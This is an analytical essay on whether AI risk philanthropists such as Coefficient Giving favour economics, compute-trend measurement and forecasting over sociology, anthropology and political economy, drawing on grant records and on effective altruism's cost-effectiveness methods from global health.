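# Economics and Growth Modeling as the Favored Social Science of AI Risk Philanthropy

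## AI risk donors, the social sciences and the claim about economics

A small group of philanthropic funders, the AI risk donors, pays for much of the independent research on whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They aim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently cripple human civilization. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the donors' money goes to technical work on AI systems and training people to do it. A smaller share pays for research on how AI may change society, and within that share the donors have a reputation for backing economics and related work: models of economic growth, measurements of trends in computing, and forecasts. Sociology, anthropology and political economy seem to have received much less.

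Much of this giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter on the history of these donors, Campos and Schiff trace the movement to utilitarian ethics (which judges acts by the welfare they produce), efforts to make charity more efficient, and concern for the long-run future. They also explain that effective altruists judge a grant by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. If ten other teams are already pursuing a researcher's question, funding her may change little, because one of those teams would probably find the answer anyway.

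Most of these donors are preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term describes consequences and leaves open how such a system would work and whether it would resemble a human mind. Artificial general intelligence usually refers instead to abilities, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The comparison with the industrial revolution makes economics clearly relevant, since that revolution's best-known effect is a lasting rise in the growth of output per person. It also makes sociology relevant, since that field took shape in the nineteenth century largely as a study of what industry was doing to families, cities and classes. The concept alone therefore cannot explain a preference for economics.

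### The donors and their size

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own. Tuna explained in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's center on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), that the couple instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project, which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, whose staff study causes and recommend grants. They look for problems that are important, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that more money could plausibly bring progress. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which range from malaria to farm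 animals. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

The AI portion has grown very fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the $330 million that Campos and Schiff report Open Philanthropy had granted in this field in total by 2023. The projected 2026 total would put AI on a level with global health, since GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a pledge of about the same size from Coefficient Giving.

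The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two reasons for the surge. Transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and organizations need to grow now to make good use of a wave of new philanthropic money that may be coming. All these figures are the funder's own count of its commitments, which it does not break down by academic discipline. The closest it comes is Berger's figure for the technical AI safety team, whose giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

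None of the other donors comes close to this scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its 2025 round it recommended $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), though about $9.7 million of that depended on recipients finding matching donations. The fund had expected to give $10 million to $20 million. For 2026 it estimates $20 million to $40 million, spread over its main round and three themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $111 million from late 2019 through 2024. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share of the 2025 money at 86 percent and biology's at 7, based on a reading of the 89 recommended organizations' websites.

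The Future of Life Institute receives large gifts, makes grants, and spends heavily on its own programs and communications. Elon Musk paid for its first grant program with a $10 million gift in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made what the institute's *Finances* page describes as a large and unconditional donation. The institute granted $372.7 million to charitable organizations in 2022 but took in only about $22,000 in contributions that year, so most of the grant money presumably came from Buterin.

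The Future of Life Institute's current scale is smaller, though rising. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* list $21.1 million in contributions and $7.3 million in grants to charities, and its *Financial Statements December 31, 2025* list $45.2 million and $26.7 million. One donor supplied 99 percent of the 2025 revenue. The amounts match only the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director.

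Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. Its total giving is hard to state because it offers the disbursement report for its Frontier AI Fund only to potential donors looking to give over $100,000. That fund supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, has granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 contributors since August 2022 and is now closing. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15.96 million in general support in October 2024, so adding up the donors' totals will count some dollars twice.

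The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale, providing initial funding for individuals and new projects. EA Funds, the effective altruist organization that housed it, announced in 2026 that the fund was closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. That total is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with roughly $1 million and will typically make grants below $150,000. Its priorities are technical safety and AI governance, with field-building and forecasting as supporting fields, and no social science is listed by name.

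Because the money is so concentrated, any pattern in Coefficient Giving's grants will dominate the pattern for AI risk donors as a whole. The smaller funds are useful mainly for checking whether other grantmakers, spending other donors' money, made the same choices.

### Four disciplines and three terms

Economics is the study of how people and firms produce, exchange and divide scarce goods. Economists typically build models, which are sets of equations that they can fit to past data and then run forward under different assumptions. A model might, for example, link the number of researchers to the pace of invention. Sociologists study groups, organizations and institutions, and often produce datasets from surveys or records of who works with whom. Anthropologists study how people live and make sense of their lives, usually by spending months or years among them, and write detailed accounts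 called ethnographies. Political economists study how power, ownership and institutions shape economic outcomes, and how those outcomes shape them in turn. They typically write institutional histories, which reconstruct how a regulator, a market or a form of ownership came about and who gained from it.

Suppose an AI company releases a model earlier than its safety staff wanted. An economist might model the race with its competitors and work out when an early release benefits the company. A sociologist might ask how the company's routines kept a warning from getting from one department to another. An anthropologist would want to spend a year in the office learning what employees mean when they call a system safe. A political economist would look at who owns the company, what its investors can demand and which officials depend on its success.

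These fields overlap, which affects any count of grants. Economists write formal models of political power, and sociologists run regressions. Forecasting is not an academic discipline, and many of the people who measure trends in AI computing have no training in economics. The claim about donors is strongest for a loose group of quantitative work centered roughly on growth economics. If "economics" means only research by economists, the total will be smaller.

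Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured as gross domestic product. Output growth is its annual percentage increase after inflation. At 2 percent growth, output doubles in about 35 years. At 20 to 30 percent, the range in the more dramatic models of AI, it doubles in roughly three or four. Productivity is output per unit of input. The simplest measure is output per hour worked, and economists also use a broader one, total factor productivity, which divides output by labor and capital combined. Compute is the computation used to train or run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations.

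The argument linking compute to economic growth is that more compute makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems take over more of the work that people now do, including research, and this raises productivity and therefore output growth. Economists dispute how strong each link is. But people can measure both compute and output, which is much of the attraction for a funder who wants to know how soon and how fast AI's effects will arrive.

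### The claim in three parts

The statement that AI risk donors favor economics bundles three claims that need different evidence.

One part of the claim is that economics has received steady funding. The comparison should be with other social sciences, because AI risk donors spend little on any social science compared with technical safety research. The most recent evidence is consistent with the claim. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks compute and AI capabilities, with $68 million over three years, and Epoch plans new programs on the economics of AI.

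Another part of the claim is that sociology, anthropology and political economy have received little. This is hard to establish because funders label grants by cause and purpose, so a grant for "AI governance" may support a sociologist without showing it. Some funding also counts against the claim. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, which invite work on how AI could concentrate authority and wealth. But each had an advance budget of only $2 million to $4 million for 2026, and both are open to lawyers and engineers as much as to social scientists.

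The remaining claim is that donors chose economics because it fits the decisions they have to make. Campos and Schiff lend this some support, attributing the donors' emphasis on counterfactual impact to the sector's roots in academic philosophy and its "preference for economic methods that favor causal inference." The donors' own procedures also resemble economic reasoning. Berger describes Coefficient Giving's traditional approach as "marginalist," which means moving money between causes until an extra dollar would do about the same good in each. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator enters a marginal utility function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. Tallinn enters similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software simulates the resulting allocations before he makes final adjustments.

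But choosing grants by economic reasoning is different from paying for economic research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators used the same curves to back a center for AI journalism and a foundation working on democracy. Tuna told Stanford PACS that philanthropy is free to support ideas that would fail a traditional cost-benefit analysis.

If economics suits AI risk funders, it is probably because growth models and trend data can help produce dated numbers or probabilities that people can later check. A funder needs such forecasts to decide how quickly to spend. When Berger explained why he now takes short timelines more seriously, he cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities and measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of how long a task AI systems can complete. An ethnography of an AI company would not have given him that evidence, though it might have helped him judge which companies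 to trust. Even so, the research does not translate easily into funding decisions. Berger wrote in the same letter that the gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan is large, and that he needs more researchers who can bridge it.

Four rival explanations would leave a similar trail of grants:

- Staff background: grantmakers with quantitative training may recognize quality more readily in work that resembles their own.
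- Ease of justifying grants: a model or a forecast is simpler to defend to colleagues and co-funders than two years of fieldwork.
- Supply of applicants: economists and forecasters may have asked for money where sociologists and anthropologists did not.
- Prior convictions: donors who already expected AI to transform the economy may have paid for research that starts from the same expectation.

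## What the grant records show, discipline by discipline

The grant records only partly support the claim that AI risk philanthropy favors economics among the social sciences. Donors have steadily and fairly generously funded forecasting and the measurement of computing trends. They have given university economists very little, roughly as much as they have given for surveys and interviews. None of the grants discussed below has sociology or anthropology as its stated purpose.

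Most of the evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's records from before it changed its name, because it publishes a short page for many of its grants. A typical page gives the recipient, the amount and a sentence or two about the purpose. Good Ventures lists the same grants on its own site, so adding the two lists would count them twice.

### Compute trends and forecasting

Three recipients account for nearly all of this money, and only one of them, Neil Thompson's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is at a university. Open Philanthropy first funded the lab in 2020 to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on the compute that machine learning methods use, and model what deep learning projects cost. The next grant was about 24 times larger, at $13.3 million over four years, for Thompson to hire staff and expand the lab (Good Ventures,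 *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*). Two renewals followed, the first listed in Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)*.

Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* lists the 2020 grant as $275,344, but Open Philanthropy's page, which its staff updated in October 2021, lists exactly twice that, $550,688. The totals below use the higher figure, which probably reflects a later addition.

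Epoch AI's funding began smaller, with $42,000 for a research group under Jaime Sevilla, who went on to lead Epoch. The grant is listed in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning*, part of a database that reproduces the funder's grant descriptions. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records $1.96 million in general support in June 2022, and the next grant was more than three times as large. In 2022 the stated purpose was to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI. Open Philanthropy added AI's "subsequent economic impacts" to the description with the 2023 grant and still used the phrase in 2025, as Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* shows.

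The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make predictions more accurate and more useful to policymakers. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy paid for his planning work in 2021 and then made two large three-year commitments. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, the first paid for a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. The second, described in Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, covers estimates of existential risk and the search for early warning signals. Smaller grants went to particular projects, the largest of which is a panel of AI experts who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic impacts, funded by $1.07 million from Open Philanthropy. Another $358,850 went to forecasting when AI systems will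 trip "tripwire" evaluations, tests for capabilities that call for extra precautions.

Through 2025, Thompson's lab received about $20.3 million, the Forecasting Research Institute about $17.9 million and Epoch about $13.2 million, or roughly $51.5 million together. Epoch's $68 million renewal exceeds that total, so "steady" if anything understates the funding for work on compute trends.

Forecasting has fared worse. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which has been inactive since March 30. It says it will keep making key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. Because of the closure, it expects to support fewer projects than it announced in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which had offered $8 million to $10 million. Forecasters who work on AI can still apply to the AI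 fund, but their main funder no longer has a dedicated budget for people who want to improve forecasting for its own sake.

### University economists

Grants for academic work on the economics of transformative AI are few and small. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $120,000 for a workshop on the subject, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab helped organize. According to Good Ventures, it gave Stanford another $165,000 for the economist Philip Trammell to run an intensive summer course, mostly for graduate students. The course money came from a call for work that builds capacity to address AI risk, so the donors may have valued the training at least as much as the economics.

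The Future of Life Institute paid $109,564 for research by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, according to the institute's *University of Virginia* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund seems to have supported Korinek as well. The totals here exclude that grant because its amount is unconfirmed, but it is unlikely to have been large, since the 27 grants in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) average about $61,000.

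These three confirmed grants come to $394,564. A broader count would add Open Philanthropy's $174,112 grant to the University of Ottawa for the Institute for Replication, which holds events where researchers re-run published studies, many of them in economics. That would bring the total to $568,676, about a ninetieth of what the three trend and forecasting groups received. The grants to Stanford and Virginia helped build a field, but they were one-off payments for an event, a course and one professor's research, while Thompson's lab had four grants in about five years.

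### Surveys, interviews and case studies

The donors have also sought qualitative research. The clearest case is Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, a call for proposals about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Ajeya Cotra largely drafted it, with Isabel Juniewicz and Tom Davidson. It invited randomized trials of productivity, but also rigorous public polls, in-depth interviews with people putting AI agents to work, and collections of thousands of real use cases, so a sociologist or an anthropologist could have applied.

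The call had closed by May 2024 after $2 million in grants. A little over half of that appears to have gone to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Two grants, $266,805 to Carnegie Mellon University and $133,402 to the University of California, Santa Barbara, paid for a shared database and taxonomy of how people use language models. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* records another $115,887 for surveys and interviews on how various groups use and perceive the models at work and in daily life. These three grants total $516,094, about a quarter of the call's funding.

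This is the best counterexample to the claim that donors fund only quantitative research, but it is a limited one because the call's purpose was to learn what AI systems would soon be able to do. Applicants could propose interviews and case studies as evidence about those capabilities. The call did not cover how AI companies are organized, how workplaces change when they adopt a new tool, or who gains authority as a result.

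Other candidates are weaker. The ARM Fund, a successor project of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers, reports that they recommended two years of funding for Noemi Dreksler to run public and expert surveys at the Centre for the Governance of AI. This is clearly social research, but it studies opinion rather than institutions. Good Ventures lists $1.69 million for *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The host organization's full name is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, but the fellows study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence in search of ideas for making AI safe. Counting the fellowship as social science would more than quadruple the total for surveys, interviews and case studies, and the increase would mostly reflect the organization's name.

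The wording of later calls shows the same pattern. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, had six subject areas, including law and a category for work on takeoff speeds, timelines and reference class forecasting (predicting from how similar past cases turned out). None of the six was sociology, anthropology or political economy. The call did welcome historical case studies and comparisons with "high reliability organizations", a concept that social scientists developed by observing operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Proposals from those fields could therefore have fit, but applicants would have had to recognize that the call allowed them. Economists were invited more plainly, since My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists "research on the economics of AI" among the fields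 in which Coefficient Giving wants to build capacity.

### The grants side by side

The table brings together the main grants through 2025. A dash marks an award date that is unconfirmed.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (Thompson) | Nov 2020 | $550,688 | Trends and impacts of AI and computing | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT (Thompson) | Mar 2022 | $13,277,348 | Same, with new staff | Good Ventures |
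| MIT (Thompson) | Jul 2023 | $2,911,324 | Same | Good Ventures |
| MIT (Thompson) | 2025 | $3,600,000 | Same | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | Jun 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | Apr 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | — | $188,558 | AI "worldview investigations" | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | Feb 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support | Good Ventures |
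| Forecasting Research Institute | Dec 2022 | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | — | $1,071,000 | Expert panel on AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Feb 2025 | $10,080,000 | Forecasting methods and risk estimates | Good Ventures |
| Stanford | — | $120,000 | Workshop on transformative AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford (Trammell) | — | $165,000 | Summer course in economics | Good Ventures |
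| University of Virginia (Korinek) | By Feb 2025 | $109,564 | Economics of transformative AI | Future of Life Institute |
| Rethink Priorities | Apr 2024 | $115,887 | Surveys and interviews on AI use | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon | — | $266,805 | Database of AI uses | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Barbara | — | $133,402 | Same database | Open Philanthropy |

The conclusion about economics depends heavily on how Thompson's 2022 grant is classified. It could count as compute trends, since his lab gathers data on computing. It could equally count as economics, since he studies the economic effects of that computing at a university and the first grant in the series was partly about growth.

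If this funding counts as compute trends, university economics has received about $0.4 million, slightly less than the $0.5 million for surveys, interviews and case studies. If it counts as economics, the total for university economics rises to $13.7 million, about 26 times the amount for those methods. Counting all four MIT grants as economics would raise the total to $20.7 million.

Forecasting raises a similar problem, since Tetlock's field is psychology, and counting the Forecasting Research Institute as economics would add another $17.9 million.

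### The comparison with technical safety

All of these sums are small next to funding for technical safety research. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a September 2025 grant of $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI trustworthy. That is more than Thompson's lab received in total over five years. The grant will also pay for a governance team, but most of the description concerns technical researchers.

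The large 2025 grants to Epoch, MIT and the Forecasting Research Institute total $17.8 million, equal to about 5 percent of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

Some parts of the record look quite different. One Open Philanthropy list has 25 AI grants, apparently mostly from early 2025, and the 24 with amounts total $27.9 million. Epoch's general support and Thompson's renewal made up 28 percent of that. The list has no technical grant on the scale of FAR.AI's, and a few grants of that size dominate a year's total. No grant title mentions sociology or anthropology, although the largest grant, $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, could support researchers from almost any discipline.

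### What a count leaves out

Coefficient Giving's own staff, whose salaries do not appear in the grants database, have produced some of the most influential research in this area. In 2020 Cotra circulated a draft report that used compute trends to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, and David Roodman published a model of economic growth over thousands of years. Davidson followed with a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth and another on takeoff speeds. Staff also wrote about other subjects, including a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, on whether AI systems might seek power.

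The cost of this research is not public, but two years of one senior researcher's pay would probably exceed the combined cost of the Stanford workshop and course. Counting staff time would therefore strengthen the case that the organization favored growth models and compute trends, even though none of that money went to university economics departments.

General support can hide money for economics or for other disciplines, because the recipient can hire whomever it likes. Good Ventures lists $620,000 over two years for AI Impacts, a group that "works to answer questions about the future of artificial intelligence." AI Impacts is best known for surveying AI researchers, and counting its grant as survey research would more than double the survey total, while counting it as forecasting would barely change the forecasting total. Rethink Priorities received $2.7 million to expand its research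 on AI governance, which could mean law, political science or economics. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation to spend at its president's discretion, and RAND employs economists alongside many other social scientists. The same page lists a $39,000 grant to a San José State professor for research on both forecasting and governance, but doesn't indicate how he would divide his time.

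Budget labels can mislead too. The two largest Forecasting Research Institute commitments fell outside Open Philanthropy's AI budget, so anyone filtering its database for AI risk would miss $16.4 million. Trammell's course is listed under capacity building.

Social research may also be funded from budgets unrelated to AI risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million on human health and wellbeing under transformative AI, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. The call, which took applications until August 21, 2026, excludes projects that only build new AI tools. Its grants could go to economists, public health researchers or fieldworkers, and a grant to any of these groups could change the totals given here.

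### Donors outside AI risk

Foundations with other aims have funded researchers whom AI risk donors have mostly passed over. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, has pledged $500 million over five years. *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* (Cummings 2026), a commentary on a grant-search software company's blog, lists the first awards, announced on May 12, 2026. Nine organizations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies how to hold AI companies accountable, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded to do AI research with communities outside the major companies.

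Another $3 million went to a public education project with the Digital Public Library of America and Data & Society, a research institute that employs sociologists and anthropologists. A $10 million open call planned for the summer seems to make up most of the rest.

AI Now's single award nearly equals all the money in the table for surveys, interviews and case studies. Cummings also points out that the coalition chose neither technical safety groups nor the Centre for the Governance of AI. So the two sets of donors barely overlap, although both say they are preparing society for AI. Spread evenly, the coalition's pledge would be $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

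Most of Humanity AI's nine recipients do advocacy, policy work or reporting rather than academic sociology, and its four themes are democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education. Its choices still weaken the idea that AI risk donors had no one to fund, since DAIR and AI Now had been working for years. It is less clear whether those groups ever wanted AI risk money. Gebru is a prominent critic of effective altruism, and DAIR may never have applied.

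## Effective altruism's roots in development economics and cost-effectiveness analysis

AI risk donors' habit of asking how much good a dollar does comes from work on global poverty, where the question is easier to answer. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show what they achieved. At the time, economists such as Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer were changing the methods of development economics by running randomized controlled trials in poor countries. In these trials, researchers randomly choose which villages or schools receive a program and compare them with the rest. Because the groups initially differ only by chance, a large difference that appears later is probably the program's effect.

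GiveWell preferred such trials as evidence, whoever ran them. Medical researchers ran the trials of insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping children from malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2014) relied on a review of 22 studies. The five that measured deaths together showed 5.53 fewer deaths a year for every 1,000 children protected.

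The measure of cost per life saved came from health economics, where researchers divide what a program costs by the health it produces. GiveWell at first took such figures from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large reference work. In 2011 its staff checked one figure and found errors that had made it wrong by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell 2017). Since then GiveWell has built its own models.

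### From a trial result to a cost per death

GiveWell bases its estimate for nets mainly on a pooled analysis of 23 randomized trials. Distributing nets reduced malaria cases by 45 percent, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). GiveWell uses that result to estimate the effect on deaths, adjusting for factors such as mosquitoes' growing resistance to the insecticide. After these adjustments, it estimates that nets reduce malaria deaths among young children in Nigeria by 55 percent.

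GiveWell's *Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria, and Zambia* shows what happens to that number for a grant of December 2024. For each $1 million spent in Nigeria:

1. Reaching one child under five costs $20.20, so the money reaches about 49,500 children.
2. About 22 percent of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500 additional children.
3. A net gives about 1.2 years of effective protection, or some 46,000 child-years in all.
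4. Without nets, malaria would kill 0.68 percent of these children a year, or about 315 of them.
5. Nets prevent 55 percent of those deaths, or about 170.
6. Dividing $1 million by 170 gives roughly $5,875 per child's death averted.

GiveWell then compares the result with giving poor people cash. It measures value in units of one person's consumption doubling for a year, and counts averting a young child's death as 116 units. Averted child deaths alone make nets about 6 times as good as cash, and they are half of the modeled benefit. Averted deaths among older people account for another 20 percent and higher earnings in later life for the other 30 percent, which brings the multiple to about 12. GiveWell adds 53 percent for benefits outside the main model, then subtracts 4 percent for doubts about the charity and 15 percent for the chance that other funders would have paid. The final multiple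 is 15, and the cost per life saved is about $4,300. That is lower than $5,875 mainly because it appears to include the older people.

The most recent large grant gives a similar figure. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029*, 2026). Dividing the grant by the expected deaths averted gives about $4,100 per death averted. An early GiveWell report had put the cost at $182 to $1,126.

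Much of this analysis relies on judgment. GiveWell says its inputs include informed guesses and that it does not take the results literally. Varying Nigeria's malaria death rate alone across the range GiveWell considers plausible, 0.34 to 1.02 percent, moves the final multiple from 7 to 22.

But GiveWell can check its estimates afterward. In 2026 its researchers used the staggered timing of past net campaigns in the Congo as a natural experiment, comparing children born at different times relative to a campaign. They found that the campaigns had cut the risk of death by around a quarter, which GiveWell took as support for its model. Other checks have found large errors. A vaccination program in Nigeria was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had forecast, partly because the local currency had lost value, according to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

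### Causes without trials

Most of what a rich foundation might fund has not been tested in trials. GiveWell set up a branch in 2011 to investigate such causes with Good Ventures. The branch took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became a separate organization in 2017, and is now called Coefficient Giving. It remains close to GiveWell and is paying $212 million of the Congo grant.

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (importance often goes by the name "scale"). Effective altruists sometimes write the test as a product:

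good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The middle units cancel, so multiplying the three factors gives the quantity that GiveWell estimates directly. The last factor, neglectedness, is higher in fields with less funding. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 percent in a field that has $10 million, but by 0.01 percent in one that has $10 billion. AI safety scored well on neglectedness and scale in the mid-2010s, when the field was tiny and the possible harm enormous. Tractability was the hard factor to estimate, and it still is.

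In 2016 Karnofsky defended a further step, which he called hits-based giving. He argued that a foundation, like a venture capital firm, can accept that most of its grants will fail if a few succeed on a huge scale. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. A grant with a 5 percent chance of producing 100 units of good has an expected value of 5, which is more than a certain gain of 3. This reasoning still multiplies probability by payoff, but it doesn't require anyone to have measured either number.

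A donor who applies one such calculation to everything tends to give nearly all the money to a single cause. Someone who gives people in the far future the same weight as people today will find reducing extinction risk far more cost-effective than bed nets, while someone who gives a hen's suffering substantial weight may fund farm animal welfare instead. Karnofsky responded, also in 2016, by proposing worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, and Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each one it found plausible.

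Calculation guides choices within a worldview, but judgment largely determines how much money each worldview receives. In global health, the calculations can be quite precise. Coefficient Giving expects that, with its 2026 money, the least cost-effective programs GiveWell funds will roughly match Coefficient Giving's own minimum standard. It has no comparable calculation for how much should go to AI.

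### Where the method changes

An estimate for AI risk replaces the malaria death rate with the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and the 55 percent with the fraction by which a grant lowers that probability, neither of which anyone has observed.

An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on the estimated reduction in risk. If a $100 million program lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 10,000, it would avert 800,000 expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive, at $125 each, far cheaper than nets. If the true reduction were one in a million, the program would avert 8,000 expected deaths at $12,500 each, and nets would be about three times as cost-effective. The break-even point is around three in a million. GiveWell's range for malaria deaths in Nigeria spans a factor of three, while the two guesses above differ by a factor of 100. No trial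 could show which of them is right.

Checking afterwards is no easier. If no catastrophe comes, the grant may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

AI grantmakers therefore rely on a model of the future instead of a measured effect. Growth models and projections of computing power can suggest when dangerous systems might arrive and how quickly society would have to respond, which is a large part of why forecasts guide AI grants. These estimates play the role of the death rate. The models are much less useful for finding the counterpart of the 55 percent, which is whether a new law, a safety team or a training program would change how companies and governments behave. That depends mostly on institutions, which economists had already accused effective altruists of neglecting.

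### The institutional critique

In July 2015 *Boston Review* published an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer praising effective altruism, with responses from eleven people, whom HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015) lists. They included two prominent economists, Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics a few months later, and Daron Acemoglu, who shared it in 2024 for research on how institutions shape prosperity.

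Acemoglu doubted that anyone could measure the social value of a donated dollar. He pointed out that economic development has lifted far more people out of poverty than charity has, so a full estimate would have to include each charity's effect on development, and he thought this was essentially impossible. If growth depends on political institutions, a watchdog such as Amnesty International might do more for the poor than a health charity, and effective altruists would overlook its contribution. He also worried that when charities provide services that people expect from the state, citizens lose trust in the state and have less reason to hold it to account.

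Deaton went further, describing development as a political problem that neither money nor technique would solve. He argued that trials capture a program's immediate effects but leave out its context and unintended consequences, including the help that aid gives autocrats. In his view, Rwanda's president had won donors' favor by improving the health of mothers and children while ruling oppressively. He also pointed out that poverty persists even though the World Bank and the big aid agencies use the same evidence as GiveWell and have far more money. He told his students to go to Washington or London and work against the harm that rich countries do, for example through the arms trade.

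Singer answered that effective altruists could take reform into account. He conceded that trials cannot test large-scale political change, but said effective altruists would estimate its chance of success and support it if its expected value was higher. He added that sometimes nobody knows the root causes of poverty or how to change them, and then treating the symptoms is the best anyone can do. The economist Eva Vivalt argued similarly in *In defense of effective altruism* that much of the criticism of what the movement had done so far was valid, but that effective altruism did not imply those choices.

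Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, called Singer's answer a rhetorical move. The complaint seems fair, because a promise to fund reform whenever it is cost-effective does not help much if, as Acemoglu claimed, nobody can calculate its cost-effectiveness. Three years later, 15 economists, including Deaton, attacked what they called the "aid effectiveness" craze for ignoring the root causes of poverty. Singer's reply in The Japan Times (2018) was less open to reform than his earlier one. He thought donors would probably do more good by helping individuals with unmet needs than by trying to remove root causes.

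The evidence since then partly supports each side. The fall in child deaths in the Congo is hard to reconcile with Deaton's suggestion that children do not die for lack of money, since donated nets seem to have saved lives in a country with very weak institutions. National malaria programs also run the campaigns, so the nets do not simply bypass the state. But the mortality data cannot show whether years of donated nets make a government less accountable, and GiveWell says it is unsure how its grants change other funders' plans over the long run.

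Donors have also moved somewhat toward politics. GiveWell now makes some grants to promote policy change. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, 71 percent of its money went to programs outside its list of top charities in 2025, the first time a majority had done so, though GiveWell attributes the shift to what those charities needed that year. Open Philanthropy went further and spent heavily on criminal justice reform in the United States, where it could not run trials of most of the changes it wanted.

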